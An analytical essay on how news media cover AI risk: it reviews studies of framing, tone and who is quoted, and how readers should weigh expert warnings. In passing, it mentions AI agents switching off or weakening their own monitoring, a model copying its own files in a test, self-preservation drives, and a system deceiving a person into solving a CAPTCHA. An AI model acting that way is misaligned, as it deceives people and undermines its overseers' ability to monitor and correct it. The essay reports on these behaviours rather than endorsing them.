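| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abusive images, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

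Existential risk ranks fifth of six categories. The researchers started with 12 but kept only those in which the model found at least 70% of the cases that human coders had identified, so its rank among all 12 is unknown. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, which is 7.2% of those that reported harms and 2.8% of all the AI articles collected.

The share of articles mentioning existential risk reached 9% in Europe and the Middle East and was lowest in Africa. Outlets with a right-wing bias mentioned it in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for those with a left-wing bias.

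The model was not very good at this task. Its average F1 score across the categories was 0.60, and in some of the categories the researchers kept, only a little over 60% of the harms it put there belonged there. To see how much that might matter, suppose it found 70% of the existential harms and was right about 65% of those it labelled existential. The corrected share would be:

7.2% × 0.65 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 6.7%

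The two kinds of error nearly cancel, so about 7% is a reasonable estimate. The ranking is less certain, because errors of this size could easily reverse the order of existential risk and content safety.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives a much higher figure for what may look like the same thing. It covers 12,385 articles about AI harms from six countries, nearly two thirds of them American. The model did far better here, with an average F1 score of 0.90 on a test set, but the categories were different and none isolated existential risk. The nearest was "AI system safety, failures & limitations", which ranged from 14.4% of articles in Australia to 21.4% in Israel, with 20.1% in the United States.

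That category includes both AI systems that pursue their own goals and ones that simply work badly. In the American articles, left-leaning outlets tended to raise complaints in this category such as easily broken chatbot safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about catastrophe and extinction. Citing the 20% as the share of harm coverage devoted to existential risk would therefore probably far overstate that share. The two studies also share a team, a news database and a date range, so agreement between them would not be independent confirmation.

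### Are North American newspapers unusually cautious?

Piper and Pearman asked whether worry about AI varies by region. The AI articles they studied were published by news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East from 1 January 2022 to 9 September 2024. A language model extracted moral keywords from each article, and they counted the article as cautionary if any of its keywords was on a list of 13 that included "risk", "safety", "ethics", "privacy" and "trust". North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary than the others.

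The gap fell to 5.0 points when the researchers adjusted for tone. An invented example shows how such an adjustment works. In each of two regions, 80% of negative stories and 40% of other stories have a cautionary moral. Half the stories in region A are negative, so 60% of its stories are cautionary (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40%). A fifth of the stories in region B are negative, so 48% are cautionary (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40%). The gap is 12 points, but it disappears when negative stories are compared only with negative stories, and other stories only with other stories. In the real data, the adjustment removed about two thirds of the gap. The remaining gap was fairly stable, staying between 3.9 and 6.3 points whichever newspaper the researchers left out.

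Piper and Pearman conclude that most of the difference reflects the general negativity of North American news rather than a special worry about AI. In a comparison set of 4,000 articles not mainly about AI, about 41% of the North American articles were negative, against 15% to 25% in the other regions. Among the AI articles, the figures were 33% in North America and 13% to 15% elsewhere. North American coverage was, if anything, slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects.

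The conclusion may be right, but the adjustment from 15.1 to 5.0 is weak evidence for it. The tone label comes from the AI article itself, and the models were asked, in the wording printed in the paper, how the story portrayed AI. A story about a chatbot giving someone dangerous medical advice will get a negative label and a cautionary moral for the same reason. Adjusting for tone therefore removes much of the gap in cautionary morals, whether the newspaper is gloomy about everything or worried about AI in particular. In the invented example, the gap would vanish in either case. More accurately, the 5.0 is the gap between articles that portray AI about equally favourably.

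The comparison articles would be better evidence, but the only tone question printed in the paper is about AI. They came from articles the filter had rejected, such as those about Air India, and it is hard to know what a model was rating when it judged how an article about an airline portrayed AI.

The share of articles classed as cautionary also depends heavily on the model. The coefficients in the paper's appendix imply that, with the first version of the prompt, about 65% of North American articles carried a cautionary moral based on Gemini's keywords and about 48% based on GPT-4o's. That difference is larger than the gap between the regions, and only Gemini's figure is above half. The comparison between regions is more reliable because both models processed every article and the adjusted gap appeared with each.

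Even if the figure were reliable, it would not measure concern about extinction. In North America, negative stories were concentrated in politics, law, media and entertainment, while stories on healthcare and computer chips were more favourable. A story about a copyright lawsuit can easily yield the keyword "fairness", which is on the list.

None of these studies includes coverage from after October 2024, so they cannot show how journalists have reported on the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 or Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

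### Hype or alarm

Vicsek and colleagues made hype testable by defining it as grand, enthusiastic claims combined with rising media attention. By that definition, the three newspapers they studied were not hyping AI in 2021–22. Attention had dipped since 2019, most articles contained no extravagant promises, and more articles expressed disappointment than contained such promises. The New York Times, for example, treated IBM's Watson system as a lesson in overselling. Media attention clearly rose after ChatGPT, but nobody has checked whether the language in the same newspapers also met the definition in that later period.

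João Magalhães and Rik Smit also reject the charge of hype. They studied The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes ChatGPT's first ten months. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's announcement of the research, journalists in all three countries presented AI as unavoidable but its effects as uncertain, and often compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. The announcement gives no article counts, so it is unclear how common these comparisons were. Magalhães nonetheless argues that journalists served the interests of the big technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it.

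His point shows why coverage can be both hyped and alarmist. A story that compares AI to the atomic bomb is frightening, but it also accepts that the technology is immensely powerful, which is what the companies want investors to believe. Vicsek and colleagues mention the term "doomsday hype" for very high expectations of what AI will be able to do combined with an emphasis on catastrophe. A sentence such as "AI will soon be powerful enough to end humanity" would support complaints about both hype and alarmism. They counted only positive expectations as hype in their own coding, which mattered little in a year with so few stories about extinction but would matter a lot in 2023.

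The charge of alarm gets some support from the rise in danger language after ChatGPT, and Ryazanov and colleagues themselves call the later coverage "more alarmist". But how negative AI news looks depends very much on what a researcher counts:

| Study | Period | What an article needed in order to count | Share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | 2009–2018 | At least one risk | 48% |
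| Nguyen and Hekman | 2010–2021 | A phrase for one of four risks | 55% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 2021–2022 | More emphasis on costs than benefits | 37% |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | December 2022 to May 2023 | A danger label in a sentence about AI | 45% |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 2022–2024 | A harm from AI | 38% |
| Piper and Pearman, North America | 2022–2024 | A negative portrayal of AI | 33% |
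| Piper and Pearman, other regions | 2022–2024 | A negative portrayal of AI | 13–15% |

The last column is not evidence that coverage became less negative after 2021, because the studies counted risk differently and sampled different outlets. Studies that count any mention of risk get higher figures because they include articles that mention a risk only in the final paragraph and otherwise promote the product. Specialist technology sites, free tabloids and business newspapers have different readers and different reasons to write about AI.

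With those differences in mind, journalists do not seem to mainly spread alarm about AI. Even in North America, only about a third of AI articles portrayed it negatively. Talk of human extinction also seems to have been absent from the average AI story up to late 2024, since roughly 3% of the articles in the 27-country sample mentioned existential risk. Readers could still remember the news as full of such talk, because 3% of a very large number of stories is still a lot, and those stories may have had more prominent headlines than the rest, though none of these studies measured prominence.

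Counting stories cannot show whether coverage of AI is "hype" or "alarm". Both words mean that the coverage goes further than the facts justify, so testing either charge requires comparing the coverage with the facts. Suppose stories about AI-assisted fraud double in a year. The coverage kept pace if fraud also doubled, exaggerated the problem if fraud stayed level, and understated it if fraud rose tenfold.

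### Why these measures miss the evidence

A news story's topic, frame and tone don't show whether it contains evidence. For example, one hypothetical story about loss of control might describe a laboratory test in which a model copied its own files in 12 of 80 attempts, and explain what the researchers had told it to do. Another might report that a famous scientist expects AI to escape human control within ten years. Every study above would probably classify the two stories the same way, because both are about existential risk, present AI as a danger and have a negative tone.

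Tone is also a poor guide to whether a reassuring story contains technical evidence. "The model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a weapon" and "Our model is perfectly safe, the chief executive said" are both good news, but only the first includes a measurement.

Counting particular complaints about AI also does little to show how often articles cite technical evidence. Vicsek and colleagues found that more than half of the articles they coded mentioned AI's shortcomings, a subject on which a journalist could easily report error rates. But one of their examples is a writer's remark that AI systems can be "clunky and erratic at times", which counts as much as a table of test results would.

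Counts of danger words can be biased against technical content in the same way as searches for "extinction". Ryazanov and colleagues' method would skip a sentence about an agent turning off the program that logs its actions if the sentence contained neither the term "AI" nor a word for danger. It would add "AI could destroy us all, a leading scientist warned" to the total for warnings. A newspaper that printed equal numbers of both kinds of sentence would appear to print only warnings.

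A search of the literature found no study that counts technical content and quoted warnings in the same sample of AI stories, though one may exist under another description. Such a study would settle whether the coverage is all warnings and no evidence. For now, neither that claim nor its opposite rests on a direct count. The specificity ratings from 2009–2018 and the tripling of the "warning" label in 2023 are both consistent with the claim, but they are also consistent with coverage that included plenty of evidence in sentences nobody coded.

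Such a study would not be very hard to do. Piper and Pearman have released their annotated dataset, and Vicsek and colleagues have released theirs, so some of the work of finding and filtering articles is done. To estimate the share of risk statements with technical content to within five percentage points, researchers would need a random sample of about 385 statements:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384

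Here 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence, and 0.5 is the share that makes the estimate least certain. They would need a larger sample than this because statements from the same article tend to resemble one another, and a still larger one to compare newspapers or years. They would also have to sample from AI stories in general, not only those a program had labelled "existential".

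## Who is quoted in stories about AI

Several research teams have counted the people quoted in AI stories. Who is quoted matters because people can only report what they are in a position to know. An engineer who read an AI agent's logs can describe what it did, while a professor who hasn't seen them can explain similar experiments or say how worried he is.

### Industry's share of the sources

The best-known figures come from Britain. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, analysed eight months of AI reporting from 2018 in six mainstream news outlets and found that industry supplied more sources than any other group. In a follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), Brennen, Schulz and colleagues found that 33% of unique sources came from industry and 17% were academics.

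The Reuters Institute's press release for the 2018 study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, adds that most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements or initiatives. But the release also gives the 33% as a share of articles, when it is a share of sources. If every article quotes one executive, one professor and one politician, a third of the sources come from industry, but all of the articles have an industry source. The two shares can differ widely in practice. In the American sample that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 155 of 208 articles (about 75%) cited someone from a company.

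The figure for The New York Times is much higher than the British one. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024), an article on the website Tech Policy Press, found that 67% of the people quoted in the newspaper's AI stories from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Barakat's longer report, *Selective Perspectives*, puts civil society organisations, such as charities and campaign groups, at 6%. The article doesn't give the number of stories or people, so it is hard to say how precise the percentages are. Three months is also short enough for one big company story to shift them.

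Barakat describes four patterns in the coverage:

- **Who counts as an expert:** Reporters called people from technology companies "AI experts", but called a professor at Berkeley an "outside expert". They tended to present people from outside the industry as sceptics, whatever those people had said.
- **Company news takes over:** A story about X's failed lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate quoted the group's chief executive on its right to do research, then moved on to Elon Musk's other lawsuits.
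- **Vague terms:** "Chatbot" appeared 180 times, while "large language models" and "natural language processing", the technologies behind chatbots, appeared fewer than 20 times.
- **Heroes and villains:** Stories set Anthropic against OpenAI, the United States against China, and people against machines.

The examples are real, but Barakat doesn't report how common most of them were, and some have innocent explanations. Reporters may write "outside expert" to show that the professor doesn't work for the company in the story, which counts in the professor's favour. "Chatbot" is a word most readers know.

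For *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology collected 905 articles about text-generating AI that ten German newspapers and magazines published between November 2022 and April 2024. They used software to find people's names, then classified by hand everyone who was quoted. People who commented on the technology appeared 1,247 times. Of these appearances, 30.1% were by people from business, 29.8% from science and 12% from politics.

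"Business" in this study includes companies that merely use AI. From July to September 2023, about half of the businesspeople spoke as users of the technology or as people affected by it. Experts from AI and software companies accounted for only about 19% of all appearances (241 of 1,247), less than a third of the share that Barakat found for commercial technology in The New York Times. Some of that difference is probably real, since many of the leading AI companies are American and the newspaper follows them closely. The German search also looked for articles about tools such as ChatGPT, and those articles feature teachers and writers, including the novelist John Grisham, who appears in the sample three times.

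Scientists and businesspeople appeared equally often, but they did not provide equal amounts of technical explanation. Among the people Lüders and colleagues classed as experts, about 41% had the skills to build AI systems, 25% offered ethical judgements, and 20% had scientific knowledge of how the systems work. Only 147 of the 372 appearances by scientists fell into that last group. The researchers see too few independent assessments of how the technology works.

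That may be right, but the researchers' categories depend partly on a person's job. They illustrate the coding with a remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI is more profound than electricity or fire. Under their rules, he counts as having expertise in developing AI because he works for a company that develops it, although the remark explains nothing about how AI works. The figures therefore show who could have given readers technical content, but not whether they did. The researchers also call their conclusions about expert status tentative because their coders did not agree closely enough on it.

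### How much attention goes to a few researchers

The 2019 follow-up to the British study looked only at academics. Brennen and colleagues used Google Scholar to list the 150 most cited AI academics in the UK and the 150 in the US. They then searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets for mentions of each person in connection with AI, from September 1980 to September 2019.

| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
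| Share of mentions that went to the ten most mentioned academics | 76.9% | 70.0% |
| Those ten academics' share of citations | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Share of mentions that went to the ten most cited academics | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Academics with no mentions at all | 92 of 150 | 84 of 150 |
| Academics with industry ties | 20 of 150 | 29 of 150 |
| Share of mentions that went to academics with industry ties | 56.6% | 71.9% |
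| Their share of citations | 15.0% | 19.3% |

The percentages cover only mentions of the 150 academics on each list, so they leave out executives, politicians and company researchers with no university post. A mention also isn't necessarily a quotation. The top row therefore doesn't show that ten people supply three quarters of the quotations in AI news.

Brennen and colleagues found no statistically significant link between how often researchers were cited and how often they were mentioned in the news. Everyone on the lists was highly cited, so the result suggests that journalists don't distinguish much between the 10th and the 100th most cited researcher, but it doesn't show that they would call an obscure one as readily.

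Industry ties were the strongest predictor of mentions. The researchers used a statistical model to compare academics while allowing for differences in citations, field, career length and gender. It estimated that those with industry ties received 34.6 times as many mentions in the UK and 20.6 times as many in the US, though with a lot of uncertainty. The simple averages give much smaller ratios. In the UK, 20 academics with industry ties shared 56.6% of the mentions and the other 130 shared 43.4%:

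(56.6 ÷ 20) ÷ (43.4 ÷ 130) ≈ 8.5

The same calculation for the US gives a ratio of about 10.7. These ratios depend heavily on a few frequently mentioned academics. Only 12 of the 300 academics had more than 30 mentions, and together they received 64.1% of all mentions. Nine of the 12 had strong industry ties, and two were philosophers, not computer scientists.

Technology companies hire academics who are already prominent, so the association does not show that a company job makes an academic famous, although the companies' large publicity departments probably help. A British journalist told the researchers that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory.

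Women made up 6% of the academics and received 6.7% of the mentions, but their share of mentions was 11.4% in the US and 1.4% in the UK. One or two well-known people could account for this difference, since one list had only eight women and the other had ten.

Lüders and colleagues describe the German coverage as dispersed because only 145 people, or 17%, appeared in more than one article. Musk appeared 33 times and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 32 times, each under 3% of the total. But these figures imply that the sample contained about 850 people, roughly 700 of whom appeared once, and that the 145 made the other 540 or so appearances, about 43% of the total. Readers of these newspapers would therefore still have come across the same people often.

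### What different sources tend to say

The choice of source goes along with the message. Vicsek and colleagues recorded who each of their 208 American articles cited, and whether the article put more emphasis on AI's benefits or its costs. An article that cited several kinds of people counts in several rows:

| The article cites | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from a company | 155 | 51% | 30% |
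| An expert from outside companies | 134 | 43% | 34% |
| A former company employee | 32 | 31% | 56% |
| A politician or official | 35 | 14% | 63% |
| An activist | 8 | 13% | 88% |

The contrast is sharper for people with a stake in the product under discussion, including university researchers who were developing it. Of the articles that cited only such people, 71% emphasised benefits, compared with 46% of those that also cited others and 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake.

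Stories that quote an independent source are 25 points less likely to be favourable, but this doesn't show that adding the source changes the tone, because a story's subject may determine both the sources and the tone. A reporter calls the developer about a product launch, but a lawyer and a politician about a wrongful arrest. Journalists can also disagree with the people they quote. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% of those in The New York Times emphasised drawbacks, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal, and the criticism in the Times articles came from the journalists.

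*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, is the closest study of sources in stories about human extinction. Horváthová found 196 articles in 33 British newspapers that mentioned AI as an existential threat in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, most of them only in passing. She read five closely and concluded that they gave little space to how such a catastrophe might happen. They quoted an influential person on the danger, often Musk, Altman or the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and then moved on to another subject.

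This is almost exactly the complaint that AI coverage offers warnings without evidence, but five articles can't show how common the pattern is. Horváthová picked them to represent different kinds of article, not at random, and one was a novelist's opinion piece that dismissed the threat. She is open about her left-wing politics and her opposition to talk of distant AI catastrophes. The Daily Mail article, probably the most sensational of the five, is a partial exception to the pattern. It described an AI system that tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. Horváthová treats this as an alarming anecdote, but an account of what a system did can count as technical content.

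### Why reporters return to the same names

Brennen and colleagues interviewed British technology journalists, who mostly cited lack of time as the reason they return to the same sources. Finding a new source takes hours, and the person may be dull or impossible to understand. Someone who gave a clear quotation last month will probably give another before today's deadline. One journalist said broadcasters in particular find a person with "a plausible manner" and then keep using them for too long.

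Some journalists at tabloids and online outlets had to meet traffic targets, which encouraged them to return to subjects that had drawn readers before. Others took quotations from press releases or other outlets' stories. A single interview can therefore lead to a dozen mentions of a researcher, and each mention makes the name more familiar to the next reporter who searches for an expert.

Companies make themselves easy for reporters to reach. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI, and few university press offices can match the companies' outreach. Reporters without a technical background may also struggle to judge which of two unfamiliar researchers knows more.

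A news story has perhaps half a sentence to explain why readers should listen to someone, so a recognised title helps. "The godfather of AI", as journalists often call Hinton, fits easily, and so does a prize. Even Field, writing for other researchers, introduces "Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Turing Laureate Yoshua Bengio" (the Turing Award is computer science's best-known prize). A source described as "the engineer who designed the test in question" would often be more useful to a reader, but gives an editor less reason to put the story on the front page.

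Lüders and colleagues cite earlier German research which found that journalists prefer experts who are prominent, reliable and concise. Actual expertise received only a brief mention. These preferences don't require a bias for or against AI. They would favour both a chief executive who promises a cure for cancer and a professor who predicts extinction, as long as both are easy to reach and speak concisely.

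### What each kind of source can know

Suppose an AI agent at a company switches off the software that monitors it, and a journalist wants to know what happened and how much it matters. Safety researchers, executives, academic critics and the people affected could each answer different parts of the question.

A safety researcher inside the company may have read the logs. She can describe what the agent did, what instructions it had and whether it had done anything similar before. She may also know whether her team had enough time to investigate. She usually can't say whether competitors' systems do the same, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from saying much. Safety researchers at outside organisations such as METR can compare models from several companies, but they depend on the access those companies give them. All of these researchers can only forecast whether such failures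 will lead to a catastrophe, even if they have thought about it more than most people.

Executives can say whether the company delayed a release, who approved it and how much money went to safety work. They are often the only people who can commit the company to changing what it does. When they describe the details of a test, they may be repeating what their staff told them. They also have an obvious interest in how the story turns out.

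Academic critics can examine whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. They might notice that researchers had told the agent to put its goal above everything else, or that ten test runs are too few. Many of these critics also study harm from systems already in use. They generally can't inspect unreleased models or internal logs, so they may have to work from what the company publishes.

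Academics and AI experts don't necessarily know about the particular problem either. Field found that many of the AI experts in his small survey were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Reporters also can't easily look up the best case against worrying about existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues note that critics such as Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, have sometimes had extensive media coverage, while academic work on their arguments is much scarcer. A journalist may therefore find those arguments in opinion pieces and social media posts rather than in papers that set out each step.

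People affected by an AI system know what it did to them, which the company may not know or want to discuss. They usually can't tell from their own case how often it happens or why. When an American healthcare program underestimated how sick Black patients were, a patient could have reported that she did not get extra care, but finding the pattern required data on many patients. Human extinction has no victims to interview, so coverage of it has to rely more on experts. Reporters covering AI agents that delete files or expose private records don't have that reason to rely on experts, because they can interview the people affected.

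One source can belong to several of these groups. A professor may also work for a technology company, and a former employee may become a campaigner. Lüders and colleagues did not count people who supplied only inside information, such as whistleblowers, as experts in the technology. This definition of expertise is reasonable, but it excludes people who may have the most important first-hand reports.

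### Do journalists rely too much on industry?

Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that research mostly shows industry leading the coverage, which often accepts industry's claims at face value, although many people in the technology industry complain of relentlessly negative stories about killer robots. Besides the British study, which he co-wrote, he cites Canadian researchers who found very few critical voices in Canada's established media, and a review of 30 studies that found largely positive evaluations of AI and a focus on its economic side.

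The objection applies to warnings as well as promises. Horváthová quotes a letter to the Financial Times whose writer compared the leading AI companies to people who shout "fire" in an empty theatre and then arrive with the fire engine. If executives both describe the danger and propose the regulations, journalists should ask who benefits. Only one of the five articles she examined seriously questioned the motives of the people giving warnings.

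Reporters have a good reason to use company sources, because much of the evidence about the most advanced AI systems exists only inside the companies that build them. Outsiders could not have reported that OpenAI's agents had weakened its internal monitoring until somebody at OpenAI told them. A newspaper that refused to use company sources would publish less technical detail about such failures.

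"Industry" also covers people with very different messages. A count of industry sources would include both Evan Hubinger, who said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and a sales director praising a new chatbot. Barakat's 67% therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the people quoted were promoting AI.

But the reply only justifies quoting company staff about things they have seen, measured or decided. It gives no special reason to print an executive's prediction about the next decade and doesn't explain why nearly 60% of the British articles were about industry's products and announcements. Most of the industry sources in that study were senior managers, who are less likely than engineers to have run the tests themselves. A journalist who needs a company's account of an incident can still ask an outside researcher whether it makes sense.

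Reporters can also get a company's evidence from a document, such as a system card. Barakat and Lüders and colleagues counted people, so a story that took test results from a system card and quoted nobody would add nothing to their figures for quotations. A newspaper could therefore print far more evidence from AI companies without changing the share of quotations that come from industry.

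## What an expert's warning is worth as evidence

People often rely on experts without checking their reasoning, and they are usually right to. A patient can sensibly take an antibiotic without reading the trials, for example. A reader who believes a quoted warning about AI trusts the expert in the same way, but may have weaker grounds for doing so.

The Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) writes in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* that reporters often lack the competence to assess what expert sources tell them. He draws on the media scholar Matt Carlson, who argues that quotations in effect serve as evidence in news stories. When a reporter quotes an expert's warning, the burden of proof falls on the expert, and the reporter avoids having to decide whether the warning is true.

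The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He suggested five things to look at:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree
- credentials, and what other experts think of their expertise
- interests and biases
- track record

### Applying the tests to AI risk

Laypeople can't check most of the premises in an expert's argument, but Goldman thinks they can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more, although a polished speaker can create the same impression. Suppose one researcher says people can always turn off a dangerous AI system, and another replies that it might have copied itself elsewhere first. A news story that gives each of them one sentence doesn't show readers whether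 the first researcher has an answer.

An expert's credentials are a better reason to trust their claims about how AI works than their warnings of catastrophe. A Turing Award shows that other computer scientists admire the winner's work in computer science. Whether humanity loses control of AI also depends on how companies, governments and armies behave, and no qualification covers all of that.

Interests can distort even sincere opinions. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI executive may play down a danger that could bring regulation, or exaggerate it to make the product sound powerful. A safety researcher's funding may depend on other people taking the risk of catastrophe seriously.

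Goldman considers a bias harder to detect when a whole field shares it, because colleagues will appear to confirm one another. This could easily happen with AI risk. People who expect a disaster have more reason to go into AI safety, and those who don't expect one have more reason to build AI, so both groups may be unrepresentative even before considering their financial interests.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. Only specialists can work out the date of a distant eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether they were right. Nobody can have a record of correctly predicting human extinction, so readers have to judge experts by their forecasts about other things. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, AI researchers have tended to underestimate how fast AI would progress. That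 is a reason to doubt them when they offer reassurance that some ability is decades away, but it doesn't show whether they overestimate or underestimate the danger.

Forecasts with near dates will help readers judge experts' warnings because they can be checked soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when three groups expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 2037 among the public. By the early 2030s, readers should know which group to trust on that kind of question.

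Individuals have track records too. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel examined the past predictions of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did as much as almost anyone to develop and popularise the arguments about AI risk. As a young man, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel saw a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. He had described his examples as cherry-picked, and after criticism he conceded that he should have explained how he chose them. He also conceded that he had not given enough support for his conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky. One critic replied that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground, and that most people without one have never made a big prediction.

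I think both are right, because they are answering different questions.

 Originality is a good reason to read someone's arguments, but only accuracy is a reason to adopt their probabilities.

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is more sceptical of experts in general. He cites evidence that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. His scepticism seems too strong for weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right and can adjust, but it is a more serious worry for forecasts of AI catastrophe, which give nobody that kind of feedback.

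### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers who agree with him add nothing to his word, and Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose an expert, X, believes a claim. The strength of that evidence is:

P(X believes it, if it is true) ÷ P(X believes it, if it is false)

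If another expert, Y, agrees, the reader multiplies this by:

P(Y agrees with X, if it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if it is false)

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, this ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if Y adopts X's opinions only 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to adopt true and false ones.

In a hypothetical case, a reader thinks a claim is 10% likely, which means odds of 1 to 9. Expert X believes such claims 60% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false, so X's belief in this one triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If expert Y agrees, is equally accurate and works from separate evidence, the odds triple again to 9 to 9, or 50%. Five such experts would raise the probability to 96%, but if the other four only repeat X, it stays at 25%.

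Agreement among AI researchers falls somewhere between independent evidence and a single repeated opinion. Two laboratories that separately find agents switching off their monitoring provide largely independent evidence. Ten researchers who accepted the conclusion of the same essay are closer to one opinion, unless they tested the reasoning and would have rejected it if it had failed. A change of mind can be a sign of such testing. Garfinkel gives the example of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who was publicly fairly dismissive of AI risk, came to take it seriously, and then wrote about why he had dismissed it.

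Language models are an extreme case of agreement from a shared source. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similar. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably echo what people have written. A headline such as "Hundreds of AI systems agree on the risk" would mislead readers if they took it to mean 241 separate opinions.

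### What a general AI expert may not know

Field's survey of 111 AI experts shows why "AI expert" can be too broad a description. He asked how well they knew several terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources. This idea is the third step of the usual argument for existential risk, and the argument is hard to assess without it.

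Of the experts Field surveyed, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it, according to his results section. (In his abstract, 21% is the share who had heard of it at all.) Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in the abstract), so many of them must have reached that view without knowing much about one of the main arguments for it, at least under its usual name.

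People can understand an idea without knowing its name, and about half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with technical terms from their own field. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research. Survey respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. The safety researchers in the survey, about 9% of respondents, mostly came from a single fellowship programme, so their agreement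 is weaker evidence than it looks.

A general AI expert can tell readers a lot about how developers train a model or why it makes mistakes. But before quoting that expert on extinction risk, a reporter should ask whether they have studied the question, and tell readers the answer. The same applies to an expert who dismisses the danger. A dismissal is much stronger evidence if the expert has read the argument and can say which step they think fails than if they have simply never come across the problem in their work.

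### Whether arguments can replace authority

Yudkowsky has argued that a good argument "screens off" the authority of the person who makes it. Suppose a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager each make a surprising claim about rocks. If we know only who made each claim, the geologist deserves far more trust. But if both then present equally strong arguments, with references that check out, the geologist's authority adds very little.

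The reasoning is that the truth of a claim tends to produce evidence and arguments, which in turn persuade experts. An expert's opinion is therefore a clue that good arguments exist. Someone who already has the arguments doesn't need the clue:

P(claim is true, given the argument and the expert's opinion) = P(claim is true, given the argument)

Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for part of the night. Darkness is a clue that the pavement is slippery only because the sprinkler might be on. Anyone who can see the sprinkler running learns nothing more about the pavement from the darkness.

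He accepts that in practice authority is never completely worthless as evidence. An expert is more likely to know about evidence on the other side, and some steps in an argument require judgement that takes decades to develop. His argument also assumes that the listener can understand the technical case. Many newspaper readers can't, and a reader who wrongly thinks they can may do worse than one who trusts a careful specialist. For example, such a reader may accept a plausible explanation of why AI systems will seek power without noticing that a premise is missing.

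The strength of that objection depends on the argument. Few readers could check a proof about optimal policies in a mathematical model, but most could see why it matters that researchers had told an agent to succeed at any cost before it disabled its monitoring. Printing the reasons also helps readers who can't judge them, because other specialists can then point out errors in public, which they can't do with a bare "I'm very worried."

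### What a p(doom) figure means

A p(doom) is a personal degree of belief that AI will cause a catastrophe. When a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rained on about one in ten of the days with that forecast. Nobody can check a p(doom) this way, because there is no set of similar civilisations to count. Someone who says 10% means roughly that the catastrophe would surprise them as much as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten.

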